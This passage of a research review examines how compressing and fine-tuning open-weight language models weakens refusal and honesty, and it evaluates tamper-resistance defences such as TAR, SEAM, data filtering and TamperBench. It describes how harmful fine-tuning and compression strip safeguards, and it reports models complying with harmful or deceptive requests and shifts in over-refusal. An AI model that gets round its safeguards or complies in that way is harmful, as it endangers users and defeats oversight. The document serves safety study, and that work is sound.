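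AWQ and GPTQ, usually at 4 bits, try to preserve the output of each layer instead. Both first run some sample text, called calibration text, through the model. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, describe how each method uses it:

- AWQ looks for inputs that tend to be large, like the 10 in the example, and enlarges the matching weights before rounding. Doubling 0.02 gives 0.04, which happens to fall exactly on a level, and halving the input keeps the product the same. As long as the group's range doesn't grow, doubling a weight halves the largest error that rounding can cause.
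- GPTQ rounds the weights in order and adjusts those it hasn't rounded yet to compensate. If the second and third inputs usually rise and fall together, it can offset the +0.02 error in the second weight by lowering the third before rounding it.

The calibration text is usually English. Chimoto's team tried other languages and mixtures, then tested the resulting models in ten languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. For Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ, a multilingual mixture cut perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by up to 3.52 points compared with English. With AWQ, perplexity fell only from 14.88 to 14.64. Replacing English with a single local language can make the model worse. Calibrating GPTQ on Swahili lowered Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.9% to 44.3%.

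Chimoto and colleagues didn't test refusal, and none of these formats accounts for it. A compression error that changes nothing important in a recipe might still change the first word of a refusal, so that the model starts to answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

### An audit of 51 versions

An app maker might check that a compressed model still writes good answers and assume that its safeguards survived too. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 51 combinations of model and format, six of which were baselines.

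Three scores measured quality: BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer; ROUGE-L, which compares their wording; and a coherence score. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to prompts designed to get around refusal, truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar calls a version a hidden danger if its quality stays within 2 percentage points of the baseline, or improves, while refusal falls by at least 10 points.

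In the table, "rejected" means a version failed the audit's overall safety check. The last column gives the largest change in refusal according to Gemma 3 12B, the main judge.

| Format | Versions tested | Hidden dangers | Rejected | Largest change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
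| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were hidden dangers. The worst was Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 61.8 points with AWQ and 68.2 points with GPTQ, while its BERTScore rose by more than 8 points in both. Anyone who checked only quality would have thought compression had improved the model. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B also became less safe, but their quality collapsed too, so a quality check would have caught them.

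The losses of 62 and 68 points are larger than any change the judge recorded, so the hidden-danger count evidently uses another measure of refusal, probably a search for refusal phrases. The difference matters for borderline cases such as the Q3_K_S version of Llama 3.2 1B, which counts as a hidden danger because its refusal rate fell by 13.6 points. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S version changed by more than 8.2 points. The classification of the worst cases is more certain, since the judge also recorded changes of over 50 points. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and the relabelling changed none of the hidden-danger classifications.

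It is less clear that AWQ and GPTQ themselves caused the damage. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in Ollama and the others in different software, which may account for some of the gap. In the audit, the relationship between quality and safety scores also changed direction from model to model for all 36 pairs of measures, but with fewer than ten versions per model, many of these reversals could be chance. The hidden dangers are much better evidence that a quality test can't replace a safety test.

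The refusal direction barely changed in any AWQ or GPTQ version examined, even those that had largely stopped refusing. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was above 0.97 in every case. Neurons that respond strongly to harmful requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true in both safe and dangerous versions, so it couldn't be used to identify the dangerous ones.

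### A cheap screen based on wording

The wording of refusals turned out to be a better warning sign. In the damaged versions, refusals were longer and their openings more varied. Kadadekar combined four changes from the baseline into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index:

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

The φ terms measure changes in the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly refusals are spread over the openings, and their average length. Each φ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest change in the audit. The weights w are larger for features that tracked the loss of refusal more closely.

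In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the share of unique openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. This version scored 0.43, which counts as high risk. With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen flagged all nine hidden dangers, one near miss and 12 other versions, and passed the remaining 23. The screen takes little compute because a program can compare the openings without a judge model.

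However, the weights, the scaling and the cutoff all come from the same 45 compressed versions, tested in English. Kadadekar advises recalibrating them for larger models, a different judge or prompts in other languages. Hausa refusals may vary more in wording to begin with, and a model that sometimes replies in the wrong language would produce new openings for reasons unrelated to safety.

The score also needs refusals to measure. Kadadekar tried it on published answers from two models, one of which refused 79 of 100 requests and the other none. The formula returned 0, normally a sign of low risk, because there was nothing to compare. The audit treats this as insufficient data, but someone adapting a model who saw only the number could mistake it for a pass. The same could happen with a model that rarely refuses in the local language.

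### Smaller average losses in other tests

A 60-point drop in refusal is unusual for 4-bit models. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with 0.135 to 1.7 billion parameters in NF4, a 4-bit format available in Hugging Face's software. After using human labels to correct the automated ones, they estimated that harmful compliance rose an average of 2.6 points, from 28.0% to 30.6%.

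Their first phrase detector missed refusals that contained a curly apostrophe or followed a long preamble. The corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusal, of which about 1.1 points were still detector error. The 2.6-point estimate also depends on the assumption that compression doesn't change how often the automated labels are wrong. If that error rate differed by 2.6 points between the original and 4-bit versions, the rise could disappear.

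The average also combines models with very different results. By the corrected phrase count, refusal fell by 18.5 points in SmolLM2 1.7B, 6.2 in Gemma 3 1B and 0.4 in Llama 3.2 1B. Yet Llama 3.2 1B did worst in the 51-version audit, even though both studies drew harmful requests from the same benchmark, AdvBench. So a 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B could be nearly as safe as the original or much less safe, depending on who compressed it and how.

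Compression to 4-bit form changed over-refusal in opposite directions in two models. On a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, the refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

### Compliance, deception and truthfulness in Qwen3

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared several kinds of behaviour in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, then ran a smaller set of tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter version. They compressed the models with 8-bit rounding, AWQ and a plain 4-bit method. All figures are percentages.

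| Model and test | Original | 8-bit | AWQ | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B: harmful requests carried out | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| 4B: deceptive requests carried out | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| 4B: TruthfulQA score | 51.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| 1.7B: harmful requests carried out | 56.7 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 77.6 |
| 1.7B: TruthfulQA score | 45.9 | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| 1.7B: incoherent answers | 3.1 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 42.0 |

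For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rise in harmful compliance after 4-bit compression amounts to 13 more requests out of 300, which could be partly chance. The 11-point rise in deceptive compliance is less likely to be chance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that it was larger because many of the deceptive requests are morally grey, while the harmful ones more obviously break rules. AWQ slightly reduced harmful compliance in this model, so it doesn't always make a model less safe.

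The smaller model's 77.6% is harder to interpret. The team marked an answer as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats, and 42% of the 4-bit answers were incoherent by this measure. When asked for an insult, the model kept repeating sentences about "insinuating". Since judges can misread broken answers, some of the 21-point rise in compliance may come from answers that are not usable.

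Yet the same 4-bit model gained three points on TruthfulQA. The team scored that test by checking which of several ready-made answers the model gave the highest probability, so the model didn't have to write anything. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether compression made the answers a nurse would read on her phone less truthful.

Other honesty measures have similar limits. In the models Abbas and colleagues tested, calibration mostly changed little. The largest apparent loss came from a tiny model that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on that test and began answering "no" more often. Word knowledge seems to suffer more at lower precision. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that models of up to about 2 billion parameters can lose word definitions below the Q4 levels while still writing fluently. At Q4_K_M, nearly all the models of 1 billion parameters or more kept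 them. Writing fluently without that knowledge is a risk for honesty, but none of these tests measured whether a compressed model still admits it doesn't know an answer.

### Larger losses outside English

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) provides the best comparison across languages. It tested Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each compressed with five methods, on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. Averaged over the three models, GPTQ reduced the share of safe answers by 1.4 percentage points in English, 7.4 in Korean and 9.0 in Arabic. AWQ reduced it by 0.4 points in English and about 4 in each of the other two languages. The 8-bit methods generally did less damage, although one of them, SmoothQuant, made all of Gemma's answers invalid.

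An English safety test would have missed most of the damage. With GPTQ, Qwen's share of safe answers was almost unchanged in English but fell from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic. Some of that drop may come from irrelevant or nonsensical answers rather than harmful compliance, because the team counted those answers separately from safe ones.

Korean and Arabic both have plenty of digital text, but for low-resource languages the available evidence is about ability rather than safeguards. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested 4-bit Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models in eight languages and found that they sometimes failed to produce valid answers in low-resource languages and in some non-Latin scripts. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025), which covers 55 language pairs, found that models under 10 billion parameters lost translation quality,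 especially in low-resource languages.

### Keeping safeguards during compression

One repair leaves the most safety-critical weights uncompressed. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight as:

safety score = I(safety) − β × I(general)

I measures how sensitive the model's errors are to that weight, first on safety examples and then on general ones, and β sets the balance between the two. With β = 1, a weight with sensitivities of 4 and 1 scores 3, and a weight with sensitivities of 4 and 4 scores 0. The team adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and compresses the rest to 4.

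In Arabic, Llama's share of safe answers rose from 24.7% with ordinary AWQ to 89.1% when 60% of the weights were protected. But the uncompressed model's share was only 31.9%, and a method that just preserves weights shouldn't nearly triple that. Without an explanation for this result, it's hard to know what the method did. The compressed model also needs too much memory for most phones. With 60% of the weights kept at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, more than in an 8-bit model, which usually stayed close to the original. Protecting only 20% lowers the average to 6.4 bits, but the team tested that version only on English safety benchmarks.

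Wee and colleagues change the goal of compression instead. Ordinary methods minimise the difference between the original and compressed outputs. Theirs also uses the base model, from before safety training, as an example of what to avoid:

loss = D(chat, compressed) − α × D(base, compressed)

D measures how far apart two models' next-word predictions are. The first term pulls the compressed model towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the base model. The second term uses only the 500 words or word pieces for which the chat and base models' predictions differ most. After a harmful request, these might include "Sure" and the first word of a refusal.

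With weights and activations both compressed to 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1% on a multiple-choice safety test using this method and 57.5% using the best standard method, compared with 62.6% before compression. For Qwen2 7B, the advantage over the best standard method was only 0.3 points. The method took about 26 minutes on a data-centre graphics card and needed no special safety data. However, choosing a safe answer from a list isn't the same as refusing, and the tests didn't cover the weight-only compression that phone apps normally use. If fine-tuning has already weakened refusal, the method would also preserve that damage, because it pulls the compressed model towards the fine-tuned one.

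In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) try to reverse such damage while compressing the model. For each layer, they first train a simple classifier on the original chat model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then compress the fine-tuned model, aiming for each compressed layer to reproduce the fine-tuned model's output on harmless requests. For harmful requests, they aim for activations well on the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model would usually refuse.

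After they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary Alpaca examples, 3.1% of its answers were harmful, and the repair reduced this to 0.8%. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the repair reduced the rate from 40.4% to 7.9%. Task accuracy dropped by less than a point in both cases. The first case is closer to what someone adapting a model with good intentions would face, but there was little damage to repair. The process took about 40 minutes on a high-end consumer graphics card.

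Tan and colleagues used English data, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 8-bit compression. A Hausa version would need a boundary that works for Hausa requests. A boundary learned from English might be in the wrong place, because Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests score lower in low-resource languages.

### Why the effects don't simply add up

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model in a low-resource language, quantized it, and measured its refusal or honesty after each step. Q-realign and *Q-resafe* (2025), a method for repairing quantized models, both combine fine-tuning and compression, but neither tests a low-resource language. Estimating the combined damage by adding the results of a fine-tuning study to those of a compression study could give the wrong answer for several reasons.

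Fine-tuning and compression can each leave a model's refusals intact but together make it comply with harmful requests, because the model refuses only while refusal scores higher than compliance. Suppose a model refuses five harmful requests with margins of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, where the margin is how far the best refusal opening outscores the best compliant one. If either fine-tuning or compression alone lowers every margin by 0.8, the model still refuses all five. Together they lower every margin by 1.6, and the model complies with two of the five.

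Compression doesn't weaken every refusal equally, but the refusals that were already weak do seem to be the ones that fail. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) describes an experiment by Razan and Shivam in which 4-bit rounding broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model. Fine-tuning may leave many more refusals weak, and a model may already have more weak refusals in a low-resource language. The combined loss from fine-tuning and compression can also be smaller than the sum of their separate losses, since compression can't break a refusal that fine-tuning has already broken.

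Rounding can also erase or magnify the changes fine-tuning makes. In the group of four weights above, 0.02 rounds to 0.04. If fine-tuning raises that weight to 0.03, it still rounds to 0.04 and the change disappears. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.01, it rounds to −0.01, so a change of 0.01 becomes a change of 0.05. Wee and colleagues cite other researchers who trained models to forget sensitive information and found that quantization restored up to 83% of it. Compression might likewise undo some of the harm from fine-tuning, or undo safety training that an adapter had added.

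Fine-tuning may raise compliance by improving a model's comprehension of Hausa, while compression may lower compliance by reducing that comprehension. These effects could cancel out in the compliance rate even if both steps had weakened refusal.

To measure how the steps interact, researchers would need to test four versions of the same model: the original, the original quantized, the fine-tuned, and the fine-tuned quantized. If C is the compliance rate, then:

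interaction = (C fine-tuned and quantized − C fine-tuned) − (C quantized − C original)

Suppose the rates are 20% for the original model, 25% after quantization alone, 40% after fine-tuning alone and 60% after both. Adding the two separate increases to the original rate gives 45%, so the interaction accounts for the other 15 points.

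## Training a model before release to resist later changes

A developer can't repair a model that is already on someone else's phone, but it can try to train the model before release so that later fine-tuning does less damage. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) groups defences by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning or afterwards. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers can use all three kinds. People who download the weights get only the defences the developer built in before release. Any other defence depends on whoever fine-tunes the model knowing about it and choosing to use it.

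Tamper-resistant training is done before release and is meant to make a model's safeguards survive later changes to its weights. Researchers mostly design it to stop people from deliberately removing the safeguards, but a method that fails to do so could still preserve them when someone is only adapting the model to Hausa.

### Simulating the fine-tuning in advance

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). This method corrects the behaviour a model would have after someone else fine-tuned it, rather than its current behaviour, as ordinary safety training does.

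Suppose a model prefers refusing a harmful request to answering it by a margin of 1.0, and some fine-tuning would lower that margin to −0.5. Ordinary safety training has little left to correct, because the model already refuses. TAR measures the error at −0.5, where the model complies, and adjusts the original weights to reduce it. For refusal, the procedure is:

1. Start with a model that already refuses harmful requests. The team used the chat version of Llama 3 8B.
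2. Make a temporary copy and fine-tune it on harmful answers for 64 steps.
3. At several points along the way, measure how strongly the copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers.
4. Work out which changes to the copy's weights would strengthen that preference, and make those changes to the original model. This is an approximation, since an exact calculation would have to trace the effect of each change through all the simulated training.
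5. In the same update, keep the original model's predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were.
6. Discard the copy and repeat. The refusal experiment used 100 rounds.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise:

λ₁ × E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after simulated fine-tuning, and E is the average over different simulations. L_safety is high if the fine-tuned copy is more likely to give harmful answers than safe ones, and L_ability is high if the original model gets worse at ordinary text. The two λ terms set the balance between these two losses.

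The gain in refusal was modest. The team put the protected model through five kinds of harmful fine-tuning, then tested it with prompts designed to get around refusal. These prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama. Even before the harmful fine-tuning, the protected model scored only 6.3 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary one, a drop that few people building a chat assistant would accept for this gain in refusal.

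TAR was much better at keeping a model from relearning specialist knowledge. After fine-tuning on biosecurity material, a TAR model designed to restrict this knowledge answered 35.2% of related multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for an unprotected model and 25% for guessing. But the TAR model's general-knowledge score was 54.7%, down from 67.3%.

Tamirisa and colleagues also fine-tuned the biosecurity version on harmless economics text. Its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. So TAR doesn't prevent all useful learning. However, this version was built to resist learning biosecurity knowledge rather than to keep refusing requests, and the learning rate was a tenth of the one in a typical biosecurity attack. Teaching a model Hausa would probably change its weights far more than this fine-tuning did.

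When TAR blocks restricted knowledge, the fine-tuned model tends to lose general ability too. TAR's developers therefore warn users with harmless aims to keep restricted material out of their training data. This could be a problem for a health project, whose texts on infectious disease might overlap with what the biosecurity version restricts.

The protection also depends on which kinds of fine-tuning the developer simulates. One kind defeated an early version, raising its biosecurity score to 58.7%. When the team added that kind to the simulations, the score was 29.7%. A developer can patch a weakness this way only after learning about it.

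*PATCHER*, a newer method, makes longer simulations affordable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how it fine-tunes a copy on harmful data, records the total change in the weights as δ, and reuses that change for many rounds of safety training:

loss = α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

L is the model's error on safe answers. The first term is this error with the simulated damage added, the second is the error without it, and α sets the balance between them.

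The main tests used Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is small enough for a phone. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the PATCHER version carried out 18.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 56.0% for a version with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on another dataset, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, so the benefit depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine comparisons, although it was developed on a much larger model and its settings may not have suited this one.

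### Making harmful training damage the model

Another approach lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but makes the resulting model useless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) does this with a method called SEAM, which controls how the model's errors respond to changes in its weights.

A gradient lists how quickly an error rises as each weight increases. Training lowers the error by moving the weights in the opposite direction. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful answers, g_h, with the gradient for ordinary tasks, g_o:

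similarity = (g_h · g_o) ÷ (|g_h| × |g_o|)

The result is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. SEAM pushes it towards −1.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of its error on harmful answers (g_h) is (−3, −1), and the gradient of its error on ordinary tasks (g_o) is (3, 1). Moving the weights by (0.3, 0.1) makes the model better at harmful answers but raises its error on ordinary tasks by about 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.0. Because the two gradients are opposite, any small change that makes the model better at harmful answers also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

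A few steps might not do enough damage, so SEAM also raises the model's initial error on harmful answers, which means that an attacker has to train for longer. Another part of the training teaches the model to refuse the same requests. The full objective is:

loss = L_unlearn + L_refuse + 0.01 × similarity

L_unlearn falls as the error on harmful answers rises, and L_refuse is the error on refusals.

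The team applied this to Llama 2 7B, using 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca. The model's average score on four general tests fell only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The most aggressive harmful fine-tuning lowered that score to below 30%, close to guessing on some tests, and made the model's answers uninformative.

The same arrangement might protect people who fine-tune the model with good intentions. If the gradients really are opposed, training that lowers the error on ordinary tasks should raise the error on harmful answers. Wang and colleagues plotted the gradients for the unprotected Llama and found the two kinds mixed together, which they consider part of the reason harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal.

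In one experiment, which comes close to an accident of this kind, they used LoRA to fine-tune both models on 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. The ordinary model then refused 90% of unsafe requests, down from 100%, while the SEAM model still refused 98%. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 24% to 14% in the ordinary model and from 16% to 8% in the SEAM model. Builders of a health app may need this kind of fine-tuning to correct a model that refuses reasonable questions about medicines or sex.

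The team also mixed harmful examples into Alpaca data. When 5% of the examples were harmful, a classifier gave the ordinary model's answers an average harmfulness score of 27.5%, compared with 5.5% for the SEAM model. That protection might help someone who fine-tunes a model on text scraped from a local-language forum without checking it carefully. With no harmful examples, neither model became noticeably more harmful, so this experiment can't show whether SEAM prevents damage from entirely clean data.

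The ordinary gradients all came from Alpaca, an English dataset. Training on Hausa text may push the weights in a quite different direction, in which case there would be no reason to expect the same protection. A counselling dataset about violence or self-harm might even resemble harmful data closely enough to damage the model, and the person fine-tuning it would have little idea why the training had failed.

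### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning certain facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. They tested the models on specialist biology questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge.

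Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A larger language model extracted key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. A simple program searched the training data for these terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage passed.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, judged the rest and removed those it considered risky.

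The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for the final stage. The weaker version used the classifier in the final stage, so it removed only 4.96% of the documents there. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, though it still took a day and a half on 80 data-centre graphics cards. A developer about to pretrain a model can add this step with little extra computation, but someone adapting a finished model can't filter the data it was pretrained on.

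The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of specialist text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what existing defences for finished models could withstand. The training still took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so it isn't a great obstacle. Finding suitable text may be harder, since the researchers who made the specialist dataset and its tests spent over $200,000.

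The result was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless text. After the same length of training on Wikipedia, the filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge. By comparison, circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations when the text concerns a dangerous subject, quickly stopped working. Tse and colleagues similarly report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for removing knowledge from a finished model. These methods only suppress the knowledge, so training on unrelated text can restore it, but such text can't supply facts that a filtered model never learned.

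*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) has since challenged the results on deliberate relearning. In a short test, the filtered model's advantage disappeared when the researchers rewrote the model in a mathematically equivalent form. They trained it on the missing subject, so the test is little evidence of what happens when someone trains the model on Hausa farming advice.

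Filtering also has an advantage when people adapt a base model, as the Chichewa project did. If a developer applies TAR or SEAM only to its chat version, the base version has none of that protection. Filtering changes what the base model learns in training, so every version built from it starts with the same gap.

The gap doesn't help much if someone supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An offline phone can't search the web, but a user can paste in a document, and some offline apps include a library of reference texts. Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous material in the prompt, so the team recommends combining it with filtering. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

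### Which harms a filter can cover

Weapons knowledge suits filtering because it consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents and that most users never need. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can't reliably suppress what they call propensities, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show these without precise knowledge. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

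A model that can write a genuine bank notice, for example, can also write a fraudulent one claiming that the bank will close the reader's account. To remove that ability, a developer would have to remove the ability to write most ordinary business letters, which would make the model useless for office work. Similarly, a model that can describe a person and use everyday language can insult that person.

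Filtering is even less suitable for bad medical advice. Text about a dangerous dose uses the same drug names and units as text about a safe one, and often only the number differs. Removing documents about doses would remove facts that a nurse's assistant needs, and a model without those facts might make up a dose. A model avoids this harm by being accurate and admitting when it does not know.

A biosecurity filter could make a model less useful for health projects. The team found no clear loss of unrelated abilities, but it left virology and medical genomics out of its general-knowledge tests because they overlap so much with the filtered material. Someone adapting a filtered model for a clinic would need to test those subjects separately.

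The filter also has to work in every language the model learns. A list of English terms would miss the same information in Hindi or Swahili. O'Brien and colleagues mention the many languages of web text as a known difficulty, but their experiment doesn't show how well a filter would work for a model as multilingual as Tiny Aya.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes another method, which aims for a similar result without repeating pretraining. It is meant to stop a released model from acquiring a chosen capability when someone later trains it on new data. The developer still has to name the capability in advance, which is feasible for a branch of virology but much less feasible for "giving people bad advice".

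### A systematic search for failures

Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the tests for it. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers often report that defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have found that the best methods withstand only several hundred. Casper and colleagues add that methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

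TamperBench tests defences in the same way and searches for their worst failures. It covers nine kinds of change and 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Two of the changes are harmless fine-tuning, one with LoRA and the other updating all the weights. For each kind of fine-tuning, the team tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, varying the learning rate, number of steps and prompt format.

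They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a measure that gives 0 for a refusal and more for harmful answers that are specific and convincing. The reported result is:

worst harm = highest harmfulness score for which ability ≥ 0.9 × original ability

The team measures ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. If a model starts at 45%, the team ignores any result below 40.5%. Without this limit, the search can choose a model that no longer refuses but has also lost the ability to give useful answers. Qwen3 8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the team selected only for the highest harmfulness score.

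All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of change. The TAR version of Llama 3 8B had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the ordinary chat version, but it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the ordinary version. Some of that gap arose because the TAR version didn't always answer in the required format. When the team used a language model to mark the answers more leniently, its score rose only to 0.24.

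The team also applied TAR and six other defences itself, to three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of changes while keeping the model useful. TAR had a slight effect on one model and none on the other two. Some ways to get around safeguards need no fine-tuning, so even perfect resistance to fine-tuning wouldn't make a model secure.

SEAM wasn't among the defences tested. The most similar one was SDD, or self-degraded defence, which trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text so that harmful fine-tuning also damages its general ability. On the Llama and Qwen chat models, SDD's average score after malicious changes was within 0.04 of the unprotected model's. SEAM works differently, so this result doesn't show whether it would also fail, but the SEAM paper calls for more tests against people who try to preserve a model's ability while making it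 harmful.

Very small models can again look safer than they are. Across the malicious changes, the 0.6-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the two models refused at about the same rate (12% and 10%), and the smaller one scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

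### Accidents as a separate design target

Someone who wants to remove safeguards can try many settings and needs only one that works. An adapter chooses settings that produce good Hausa and has no reason to search for the most harmful ones. A defence against accidents should therefore be judged on a different quantity:

- for a determined opponent, the highest H(s) over all settings s;
- for well-meaning adapters, the average Σ p(s) × H(s).

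H(s) is the harmfulness of the model after fine-tuning with settings s, and p(s) is how often adapters use those settings.

Suppose there are ten equally common ways to fine-tune a model. Without a defence, five produce a harmfulness score of 0.05 and five produce 0.85, so the average is 0.45. If a defence lowers four of the high scores to 0.05, the average falls to 0.13, but the worst case is still 0.85. A test like TamperBench would record no improvement, although the defence would have protected four in five of the people adapting the model who would otherwise have released an unsafe one.

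TamperBench contains some evidence that real defences can behave this way. One of its Llama versions uses contrastive representation learning (CRL), which makes the model's internal representations of harmful requests resemble one another so that it can't answer them in detail. After harmless fine-tuning on 1,350 passages from books, its average harmfulness score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary chat version. After malicious changes, both scored 0.85. Unlike the TAR version, the CRL version had roughly the same general ability as the ordinary chat version.

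That is a moderate improvement in one model. Both figures come from the most harmful settings the team could find, even though the data was harmless. Ordinary adapters would probably get lower scores, but the results don't show whether CRL would help them more or less than it did here.

The best evidence for treating accidents separately from determined removal comes from a comparison of weak and strong changes. In the weak version, the team limited LoRA fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. They adjusted the settings of two defences to resist this, then searched again for fine-tuning settings that would defeat them.

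One of the defences, Booster, penalises a model if a single step of harmful training would teach it much:

penalty = λ × (h before the step − h after the step)

Here h is the error on harmful answers. If one step lowers h from 5.0 to 4.0, the penalty is λ. If it lowers h only to 4.9, the penalty is a tenth as large.

With the adjusted Booster, Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score after the weak change fell from 0.56 to 0.07, and the score of the base version of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.56 to 0.41. An adjusted and simplified form of TAR lowered the score of the Llama chat version from 0.39 to 0.22. After full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness scores were still at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

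Adjusting the settings usually reduced the loss in capability as well. For the Llama chat version, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14 percentage points with its default settings and by 8 with the adjusted ones. An 8-point loss is still large for a small model that already struggles with the local language.

The weak change includes some deliberately harmful examples, so it isn't a true accident. It resembles a project with a few bad examples in its data more than one with clean data. A defence designed for accidents can still fail. RSN-Tune, which strengthens neurons that matter for safety but not for general tasks, was made for harmless fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested both their own version and the original code, and found no improvement in refusal after harmless fine-tuning with either.

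Partial resistance to accidents seems achievable, at least for short fine-tuning in English. Some unprotected models already have it, as Qi and colleagues found with Gemma 1.1 7B. Resistance to determined opponents seems much harder to achieve. Every model in TamperBench failed at least one test, even though the search covered only 40 combinations for each kind of fine-tuning.

### Learning a language is a large change

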